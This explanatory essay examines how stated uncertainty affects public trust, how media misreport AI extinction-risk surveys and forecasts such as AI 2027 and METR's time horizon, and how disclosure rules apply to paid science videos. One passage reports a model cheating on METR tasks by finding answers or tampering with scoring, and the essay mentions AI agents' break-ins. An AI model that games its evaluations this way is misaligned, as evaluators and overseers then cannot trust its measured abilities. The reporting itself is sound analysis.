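Experiments on stated uncertainty have used subjects other than AI risk, mainly official statistics and COVID-19. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, one group read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower". Other texts were about tigers in India, global temperature and, in the last experiment, migration.

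The researchers pooled the four experiments. The table shows the average effects, in standard deviations, compared with mentioning no uncertainty. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Explicit statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

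The numeric range barely reduced trust in the source. The vague statement reduced trust more, probably because it set no limits. A reader who learns only that a number could be somewhat higher or lower doesn't know whether it might be off by a thousand or by half a million. It is reasonable to trust a number somewhat less after learning that it is uncertain. Communicators have more reason to worry about losing trust in themselves, because people could then ignore the next number as well.

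In the migration experiment, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else.

The wording of the range mattered too. In the third experiment, participants read about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly lower trust in the number, but giving the range without the central figure did, as did writing "±99,000". The word "estimated" did not lower trust either, but people who read it thought the number just as certain as those who saw no hedge. A presenter who puts "an estimated" before a figure therefore probably doesn't convey any uncertainty to the audience. A one-word sponsor label could similarly fail to inform them about the sponsorship.

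People also paid little attention to how wide a range was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range in the second experiment, participants found the number no more or less uncertain. They understood that there was doubt but not how much, perhaps because the text didn't tell them what a normal range would be.

### The trial with BBC News

On 15 October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues tested the effect of reporting a figure with a numerical range on the live BBC News website. Readers of an article about the labour market saw one of three versions at random. The first gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, the second as "an estimated 3.9%", and the third added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". After the opening paragraph, the article invited readers to take a short survey. The final sample included 1,531 people.

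Readers who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw the plain number (3.56 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. This is good evidence that a newsroom can print a range without losing readers' trust. But people who fill in a survey on a BBC article may trust such sources more than most people do, and they rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7. The trial also didn't include the explicit statement of uncertainty that had reduced trust in the online experiments, so it can't confirm that vague wording reduces trust in a real news article.

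*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The vague statement also lowered trust in the source by 0.12, but the range had no significant effect on it. These differences are tiny, and only a very large sample could detect some of them. Several of the researchers also worked on the earlier study, so a replication by an independent team would add more confidence.

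Because all these numbers describe the present or the past, Kerr and colleagues ran a second study, in which 2,309 British adults read either an estimate of recent daily deaths or a projection for the coming week. The projection was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Participants saw the projected numbers as more uncertain, except when they had read the vague statement, but trusted them no less. Adding the range did not significantly reduce trust. The researchers used real figures to avoid misleading anyone during a pandemic, so the ranges for the present and the future differed in width as well as in date.

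The evidence is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who were shown predicted COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists in general. A one-week-ahead projection also differs greatly from a forecast of extinction, which has no track record and no agreed model behind it.

### When experts disagree

Audiences may react differently to a range of p(doom) estimates, which mostly reflects disagreement among people, than to a range around an unemployment figure, which comes from one body using one method. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes an experiment on a supposed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People found the sources less credible when half the experts said studies showed a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain.

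Other studies in the review complicate this. In one by Jensen, readers of news stories trusted scientists and journalists more when the scientists behind the research admitted its uncertainties. In a later study by Jensen and colleagues, trust was higher when unaffiliated researchers raised the doubts. People may respect a scientist's candour in some cases and an outsider's independence in others, but two conflicting results aren't enough to show when each matters.

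The closest evidence on AI comes from AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal survey of Americans that compares how far different arguments raised people's p(doom). Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, and the argument from expert opinion did worst. That is awkward for SciShow and Rational Animations, which both relied on the Statement's signatories. It could also be a good sign, if people want reasons as well as experts' names.

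A comment published by AI Impacts says that adding counterarguments "dramatically reverses the sign", meaning that opinion moved the other way. The commenter suspected that people were reacting to the mere existence of a counterargument, and suggested following each one with a reply to see whether the effect disappeared. If so, a presenter could cancel the effect of a strong argument on either side by adding a weak objection. But the survey was casual and would need repeating with a larger sample and objections of known quality.

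False balance misleads people about how expert opinion divides, so an experiment on it has to ask them about that division. The aluminium study comes close, but it described an even split and measured trust in the sources. Researchers could instead tell all participants that 90 of 100 specialists hold one view, then show half of them a debate with one speaker from each side. If those who watched the debate later guessed that only 60 specialists held the majority view, the format would have misled them even though every statement in it was true. To run this experiment on extinction risk, researchers would first need a sound figure for the share of experts on each side.

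## How to report a contested AI forecast accurately

Surveys of AI researchers come closest to showing how experts are divided on extinction risk, but journalists often misreport them. Anyone can check a report of an extinction forecast against what the forecaster claimed, even though nobody can yet check whether the forecast is true. To judge the report, the audience needs to know what event the forecast is about, by what date, how probable the forecaster thinks it is, and on what conditions. They also need to know how the forecaster arrived at the number, whose opinions it reflects, what record and interests those people have, and who disagrees.

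### "Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction"

Versions of this claim circulated widely in 2023. In a New York Times essay, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors described a survey of over 700 researchers, half of whom had put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or more. The survey was the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016.

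The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied (17%). To keep the survey short, it put many questions to only some of them, chosen at random. One such question was about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer, which is the middle one when all the answers are put in order, was 10%. According to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 162 people answered it:

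162 ÷ 738 = 22% of those who replied
162 ÷ 4,271 = 3.8% of those invited

The claim about "half of AI researchers" comes from about 81 people in a random group of 162. A group that size can represent all 738 respondents with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The bigger problem is that 83% of invited researchers didn't reply, and nobody knows what they think.

An accurate sentence would be: "In a 2022 survey, half of 162 machine-learning researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans' failure to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of human power." A presenter can say that in about 15 seconds. With more time, the presenter should add that another 149 people gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of the same outcome from AI advances in general.

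Coverage of the 10% forecast should mention the loss of human power as well as extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, warns that shortening the question to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents wrote that they had other catastrophes in mind, so literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 10%.

Critics often suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond. AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that this doesn't explain the results of its 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. But only 15% of those invited took part, so even a modest difference between them and the rest would matter. If 47% of participants saw at least a 10%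 chance of catastrophe but only 35% of non-participants did, the share among everyone invited would be

0.15 × 47% + 0.85 × 35% ≈ 37%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey focused on extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern. Both have a point, because a question that doesn't specify a mechanism can measure a person's total worry, but two people who answer 10% may be imagining quite different disasters.

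### How wording moves the answers

The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants and asked about catastrophe in four ways. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Event in the question | People | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
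| The same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The last event is one way the second could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate is twice as high. AI Impacts saw the same pattern in 2022 and suggested that it was either noise or the result of people finding a more specific story easier to believe.

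The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the share of respondents who chose 10% or above rose only from 47% to 51%, a gap small enough to be chance. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median makes this jump as soon as slightly more than half of them reach 10%. A reporter who gives the share as well as the median avoids making a small difference look large.

Journalists made other mistakes with the same survey. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% a mean, but it was the median answer to the general question. The mean was 16.2%, because some respondents gave very high estimates. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* began by giving a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but that wording fits the question about control, for which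 the median was 10%. The headline also makes the median sound like a view the researchers shared. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero and nearly half put it at 10% or more.

Wording affects dates even more. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, yet the answers differ by nearly 70 years, and the researchers don't know why.

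The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Some people named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do the tasks, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. A report that "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" is accurate only for one definition of human-level AI, and only when the answers to both forms of the question are averaged.

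### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned, but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

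The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled since 2023, from 5% to 10%. But across all three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 people gave at least 10%. Weighting the 2023 versions by the number of people who answered each gives

(1,321 × 47% + 655 × 41% + 661 × 51%) ÷ 2,637 ≈ 47%.

The share rose by about four points, and the mean for the general question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The headline "Researchers' estimate of extinction risk doubles" would be defensible as a description of the median, but it would badly exaggerate how much opinion had changed.

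The expected date for machines to do every task moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for every occupation from 2116 to 2098. These answers predate the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, so they can't show how researchers reacted. AI Impacts also thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it used to find researchers.

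To claim a trend in opinion, a reporter would need two surveys with the same wording and similar samples. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the December 2024 survey, 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and another 34% chose faster progress. Opinion may well have changed after the events of 2026, but these results can't establish that because the questions are different. Someone may support a pause at the frontier and still be optimistic about faster progress in medicine.

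### AI 2027 as a story and as a forecast

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence. It has two endings, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which the United States slows down and people keep control.

So detailed a story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole has a probability of

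0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

The story was also based on forecasts, which could be roughly right even if many of its details were wrong. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought 2027, the year in the title, was the most likely single year, but his median was 2028 because his forecast had a long tail of later dates.

The 80,000 Hours video introduces Kokotajlo as a forecaster with an impressive record, then tells the scenario as a story. One critic thought viewers needed to know that the forecast depends on the authors' intuitions, that their choice of model largely determined its result, and that it relies on a disputed measure of AI progress. The critic also complained that the video suggested wide agreement among experts.

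The second caveat is easiest to understand with an example. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Then the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The model therefore predicts unlimited ability within 40 months, whatever length of task AI can do today. This prediction comes mostly from the assumption that doublings keep getting faster. That assumption could still be correct, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research, but a viewer who knows about it can ask what supports it.

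The video expressed some doubt in its "Zooming Out" chapter, but most views had ended by then. The chapter meets the critic's objection only if it makes clear how much the date depends on the authors' judgement. A sentence at the start would have worked better: "This is one possible future, and its authors think it will probably take longer."

The complaint about agreement is stronger. When the video came out in July 2025, the 50% dates in the latest AI Impacts results were 2047 and 2116, 20 and 89 years after 2027. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Either group could be wrong, but viewers should know that the scenario's dates were much earlier than most researchers expected.

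The authors have been fairly open about their record since then. In early 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had been very roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that speed, the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would become about 51 months, ending in mid-2029. In late 2025, Kokotajlo had already moved his estimate to around 2030. In January 2026 he gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

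The estimate then moved earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An outlet that had reported the later dates as the collapse of AI 2027 would now have to reverse its account. Forecasters should change their estimates when new evidence arrives, so a report should state when the forecast was made as well as the date it gives.

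### METR's time horizon

The disputed measure behind AI 2027 is METR's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same ones. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

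A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. People often take it to mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, but the model may need only minutes for these tasks. A manager who wants reliable work would care more about the 80% horizon, which is much shorter (a quarter of the 50% horizon if *k* is 1).

Even forecasters can leave a probability out of a heading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has the heading that experts predict AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, but the median expert gave this only a 50% chance, as the text below the heading makes clear. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put the date for a 50% chance at 2028, and the public put it at 2037. A careless reader could easily mistake the 80%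 success rate for the experts' confidence.

In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how strictly METR scored cheating, which means getting credit for a task without doing it, for instance by finding the answers or tampering with the scoring. The estimate was 11.3 hours under the strictest scoring, 71 hours under an intermediate method and over 270 hours under the most lenient.

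The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, and it comes entirely from a decision about scoring. If the horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. METR did not regard the June figures as robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A channel could truthfully report METR's measurement as "over 270 hours" to dramatize AI progress, or as 11.3 hours to play it down. An accurate report would give the lower figure, add that it rises to over 270 hours if cheating counts as success, and explain why. The cheating is also worth reporting, since cheating on a test is evidence about AI risk whatever the model's time horizon.

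Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent sceptics, think it is misguided to use METR's graph to predict what future AI will be able to do. Someone can accept the past measurements and still doubt the extrapolation, because success on neatly scored software tasks may not carry over to messier work.

### Evan Hubinger's "greater than 10%"

Hubinger's personal estimate is clearer than most because it has an event (AI kills all humans), a deadline ten years away (September 2036) and a minimum probability.

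Some reports were less careful. The summary above the article in Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade". The first change turns one person's view into a group's, and the second cuts the period by more than half. If the risk were 10% over ten years and spread evenly, the risk by the end of 2030, a little over four years away, would be

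1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 4.4%.

Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but there was no basis for using the shorter period in the summary. The article itself gives the correct period.

The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* combines two of the researcher's statements. He wrote that AI *could* kill everyone and, separately, that he put the chance of this happening at over 10%. The headline therefore gives the chance that AI could kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than his estimate of the chance that it will. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reported the forecast accurately in an endnote, including the decade it covered and the fact that it was a personal estimate.

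Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In the same interview he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." A report that quotes only one of these statements misrepresents him.

Hubinger's job bears on his estimate. He works on the problem every day and sees research that outsiders don't. He is also paid by a company with an interest in how people see AI, and his field matters more if the danger is real. In a series of interviews by Palisade Research, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because an AI lab pays her, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

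A forecaster's interests alone don't show that a forecast is wrong, and sceptics deserve the same scrutiny. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander lists several occasions since 2019 on which, he says, Pinker doubted that language models would keep improving and they then did. It is fair to cite such a record, but Alexander chose the examples and co-wrote AI 2027. Someone who was wrong about language models could also still be right about extinction.

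### Whether a p(doom) can be tested

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to putting any percentage on existential risk. 聯合新聞網 reports her saying that there is no concrete example of how superintelligence would lead to doom, and that the claims are unscientific because nobody can falsify or verify them.

A single probability is always hard to refute. If a weather forecaster says there is a 10% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been good. Over hundreds of days, though, anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days with that forecast. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is

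(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Saying 10% scores 0.01 if there is no rain and 0.81 if there is. Lower scores are better, and the average over many forecasts shows who is worth listening to.

Extinction happens at most once, and nobody would be left to do the scoring. Survival until 2036 would say little either, because someone who puts the risk at exactly 10% gives survival a 90% chance. A sceptic who puts it at 0% gives survival 100%, so survival would favour the sceptic by a factor of only

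1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1.

Khlaaf is therefore right that Hubinger's number can't be tested directly in any useful way, but a claim that the risk is zero is equally hard to test.

The usual reply is that a probability can describe a person's degree of belief, even when there is no frequency to measure. The mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this view in the 1920s and 1930s. They treated a belief as a willingness to bet, which lets us show that some sets of beliefs are mistaken. For example, we can tell without waiting until 2036 that it is a mistake to think extinction from uncontrolled AI is more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. We can also score forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, such as when a model will reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours, although accuracy on those questions may not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

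AI Impacts also argues that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide to speed up or restrict a technology, so refusing to state a guess only hides it.

One weakness of this defence is that people may have no stable number to report. AI Impacts discusses a study in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that survey respondents who had thought hard about advanced AI gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. More replications would help settle the question.

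Hubinger's figure is best treated as evidence of what an informed person believes. "Hubinger's personal estimate is more than 10%" is accurate, while "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" makes the same number sound like a measurement. Experiments on other subjects suggest that stating a range costs a communicator little trust, so a presenter can show how widely such beliefs differ:

| People | Event | Median |
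|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | The same | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk, beforehand | The same, if AI development continues unimpeded | 50% |

The first four rows come from Grace and colleagues and from Portfolio, and the last from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The highest median is over 130 times the lowest, partly because the events and the people forecasting them differ. Superforecasters have the best general forecasting records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

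### What "most AI experts" say

The Philadelphia Inquirer published the unsourced statement that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". None of the AI Impacts questions tests this statement directly, but several come close.

Some answers support the statement. In 2023, 55% of researchers said people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Most also expected machines to take decades to do every task better than people, so few can have thought the danger was imminent. In a separate survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, but AI Impacts reports that the survey's response rate was 4%.

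But readers could easily conclude that most experts dismiss extinction risk, and the evidence is against that. In December 2024, 51% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The statement is probably true because of the word "imminent", which many readers will miss. A better version would be: "Most AI researchers don't expect such powerful AI within the next few years, but in a recent survey about half saw at least a 10% chance that AI eventually causes extinction or something comparable."

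*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the opposite error when it claims a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites, among other figures, a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The other 62% did not, so the survey doesn't show a consensus, though many of them may have thought a smaller chance significant. The paper also puts the survey figure beside Dario Amodei's 10–25% chance of something going "catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, although people could survive the event he describes.

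A reporter can give a false impression of consensus by choosing whom to interview. Palisade's series includes Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who says at least 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. SMARTmania handled this well by reporting that caveat and then giving the AI Impacts results for a wider group.

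False balance is harder to spot here than in a debate about vaccines, because researchers are divided. A debate between someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% would be reasonably fair. A debate between a guest who is sure AI will kill everyone and one who calls the idea absurd would leave out most of the field. In 2022, only a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and in December 2024, only 26% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more.

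The two sides also overlap. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A producer could present the same researcher as either an optimist or a doomer.

### 2027 or 2050

The AI Futures Project's latest title gives the year 2027, while the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is 2050. The two dates are for different events, so a headline presenting them as a 23-year disagreement about when AGI will arrive would be misleading.

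| What to report | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Date | 2027 | 2050 |
| Probability | None in the title | 50% |
| Conditions | None in the title | AGI arrives before 2100 |
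| Method | The authors' judgement and a model of AI progress | Survey |
| People | A small group of forecasters | Experts chosen for the panel |
| Record and interests | Wrote AI 2027, whose 2025 predictions ran ahead of events | Repeats its surveys, so others can score the answers |
| Who disagrees | Most surveyed researchers, who expect slower progress | AI Futures, and slightly the superforecasters, who say 2047 |

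An intelligence explosion could begin once AI can do the work of AI researchers, even if it is still worse than a good lawyer or architect. That explains some of the gap but probably not most of it, because people who expect an explosion in 2027 would expect AI to overtake lawyers soon afterwards.

The condition in the panel's forecast is easy to miss. The median panelist in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI exists before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that this happens. As a rough estimate, the chance of AGI by 2050 without that assumption is

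0.8 × 0.5 = 40%,

so the date by which it is more likely than not must be later than 2050.

Coverage can also misstate what a forecast date represents. 聯合新聞網 reports that AI Futures expects superintelligence in December 2028 at the earliest. But in January, Kokotajlo had given it a 10% chance by 2027, so December 2028 was probably a median or most likely date that someone misreported as the earliest.

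Even the Forecasting Research Institute has misreported its own survey. It asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected, as *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges. The two measures differ because someone certain that progress will be slow could still answer 23% if they expect a minority of colleagues to call it rapid.

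A median date also hides disagreement within a panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. A presenter can report both figures as quickly as the median.

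Sometimes an article asks about one event and reports a forecast for another. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, asks whether AI will kill us all, answers "probably not" and then turns to a Forecasting Research Institute question about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That threshold is about 800 million deaths, which would be horrifying but not extinction. The chance of extinction must be lower, because everyone dying would also count as 10% dying.

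A heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* says that experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That one line includes the event, date, probability and condition, as well as who made the forecast.

A short video can treat the two AGI forecasts the same way: "One group of forecasters now expects AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027. In a survey this spring, the typical expert gave AI an even chance of outperforming top professionals at all desk work by 2050, assuming it happens this century."

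## Rules and duties for channels that teach

Most disclosure laws cover advertisements for products or election candidates, so they usually don't apply to a science video about a dangerous technology. The European Union's regulation on political advertising comes closest to covering a paid video about AI legislation, while American federal rules mostly don't cover such videos. Voluntary codes set higher standards, but creators can ignore them.

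An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A nonprofit that wants the law to require licences for AI companies pays a science channel $20,000 for a 15-minute video on extinction risk. The nonprofit reads the script and asks for changes. At the end of the video, the presenter asks viewers to write to their representatives in support of a licensing bill.

### American rules

The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, publishes Endorsement Guides that explain how it applies the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Creators who praise a product must disclose any connection to the seller, such as payment or free goods, that could affect how much weight viewers give the praise. The disclosure must be hard to miss, so a line in the description isn't enough for a spoken endorsement.

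The Guides apply to messages about products, a term that includes services, companies and industries but not bills or opinions, so the licensing video probably falls outside them. If the presenter also spent half a minute recommending a course that the nonprofit sells, the Guides would require a disclosure for that segment but not for the rest of the video.

The Guides count an industry as a "product", so they may apply more clearly to some of the AI industry's political campaigns than to those of the safety groups. An influencer paid by Build American AI to praise American AI was arguably endorsing an industry. The group could reply that it was arguing for legislation, and American courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising.

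The FTC also has little power over genuine charities. Its authority covers businesses, but it covers nonprofits only if they work for the profit of their members, as a trade association may. The FTC could act against a channel, which is probably a business, but not against most charities that might pay the channel.

Federal election rules don't help much either, because the video doesn't mention a candidate. Even when a campaign pays a creator to support a candidate, viewers may not be told. In 2022 the Federal Election Commission adopted a rule on internet advertisements but left out proposed wording, "promoted for a fee", that might have covered paid creators more clearly. California goes further and requires people to disclose when a campaign committee pays them to post about a candidate or ballot measure, but that requirement doesn't cover posts about a bill in Congress.

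Federal lobbying law requires registration for contacts with officials, but not for appeals to the public. A charity that receives tax-deductible gifts must limit its spending on such appeals and report it on its tax return, but people watching a video won't see that return. A 501(c)(4), such as ControlAI's American arm, can spend without limit on appeals to the public.

### The British code and YouTube's label

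The British advertising code depends more on editorial control. It treats a piece as an advertorial if the marketer paid for it and controlled its content, and advertorials must be clearly recognisable as advertising. If the nonprofit could insist on its changes to the script, the video probably needs a label such as "ad". If it gave money but had no say over the content, the video looks more like ordinary sponsorship, which the code mostly doesn't cover.

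The code exempts claims whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum. That exemption probably doesn't cover a video about a bill, in which case the nonprofit would also need evidence for its factual claims. It would have trouble justifying a line like the one in the Rational Animations script, that many scientists "expect" AI to kill everyone, if its only evidence were the Statement on AI Risk.

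British television has much stricter rules. The Communications Act 2003 bans political advertisements there, including those that aim to change the law, so the nonprofit couldn't buy a slot for the same appeal.

YouTube's rules cover the invented case wherever the channel is based. Creators must tick a box if a third party paid for a video or for a message in it, and viewers then see the words "Includes paid promotion" for the first few seconds. The label doesn't name the payer, and it would be the same on the licensing video as on a video with a 30-second advertisement for headphones.

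### Whether the EU regulation covers the video

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers paid messages that are both likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or a legislative or regulatory process, even if the sponsor isn't a party or politician.

The regulation applies to advertising distributed in the EU even if the sponsor and the creator are elsewhere. But the process that the video tries to influence must be at "Union, national, regional or local level", which almost certainly means a process in the EU or one of its member states. A video that asks Americans to write to Congress would probably fall outside the regulation even if many Germans watched it. If the same video asked viewers to write to members of the European Parliament, it could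 fall under the regulation.

The bill must also exist or be in preparation. *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a European Commission consultation draft, limited the legislative test to existing processes. These included preparatory stages if there was enough evidence, such as a public consultation, that a proposal was under way or imminent. The draft had no legal force, but it gives a reasonable idea of how officials read the regulation.

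Suppose three versions of the video differ only in their last minute:

| Appeal to EU viewers | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "Tell your representative to support the licensing amendment now before Parliament" | Political advertising |
| "Tell your representative that AI needs a licensing law", with no proposal in preparation | Probably not |
| "Read more about AI risk on the nonprofit's website" | Probably not, unless other features link it to a pending law |

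The second result is a gap in the labeling requirement, because much campaigning for AI legislation aims to get a bill started. A nonprofit could pay for a year of videos that build demand for a law, and it would have to label only those that appear after officials start work on it.

To decide whether a video is political advertising, authorities have to consider the whole message, including its sponsor, timing, audience and objective. The Commission's draft listed calls to action and a sponsor's political agenda as signs of political advertising. Under the regulation, a video's effect alone can't establish its link to a law, so an unpaid or neutral explainer doesn't become political advertising just because it spreads widely and alarms a parliament.

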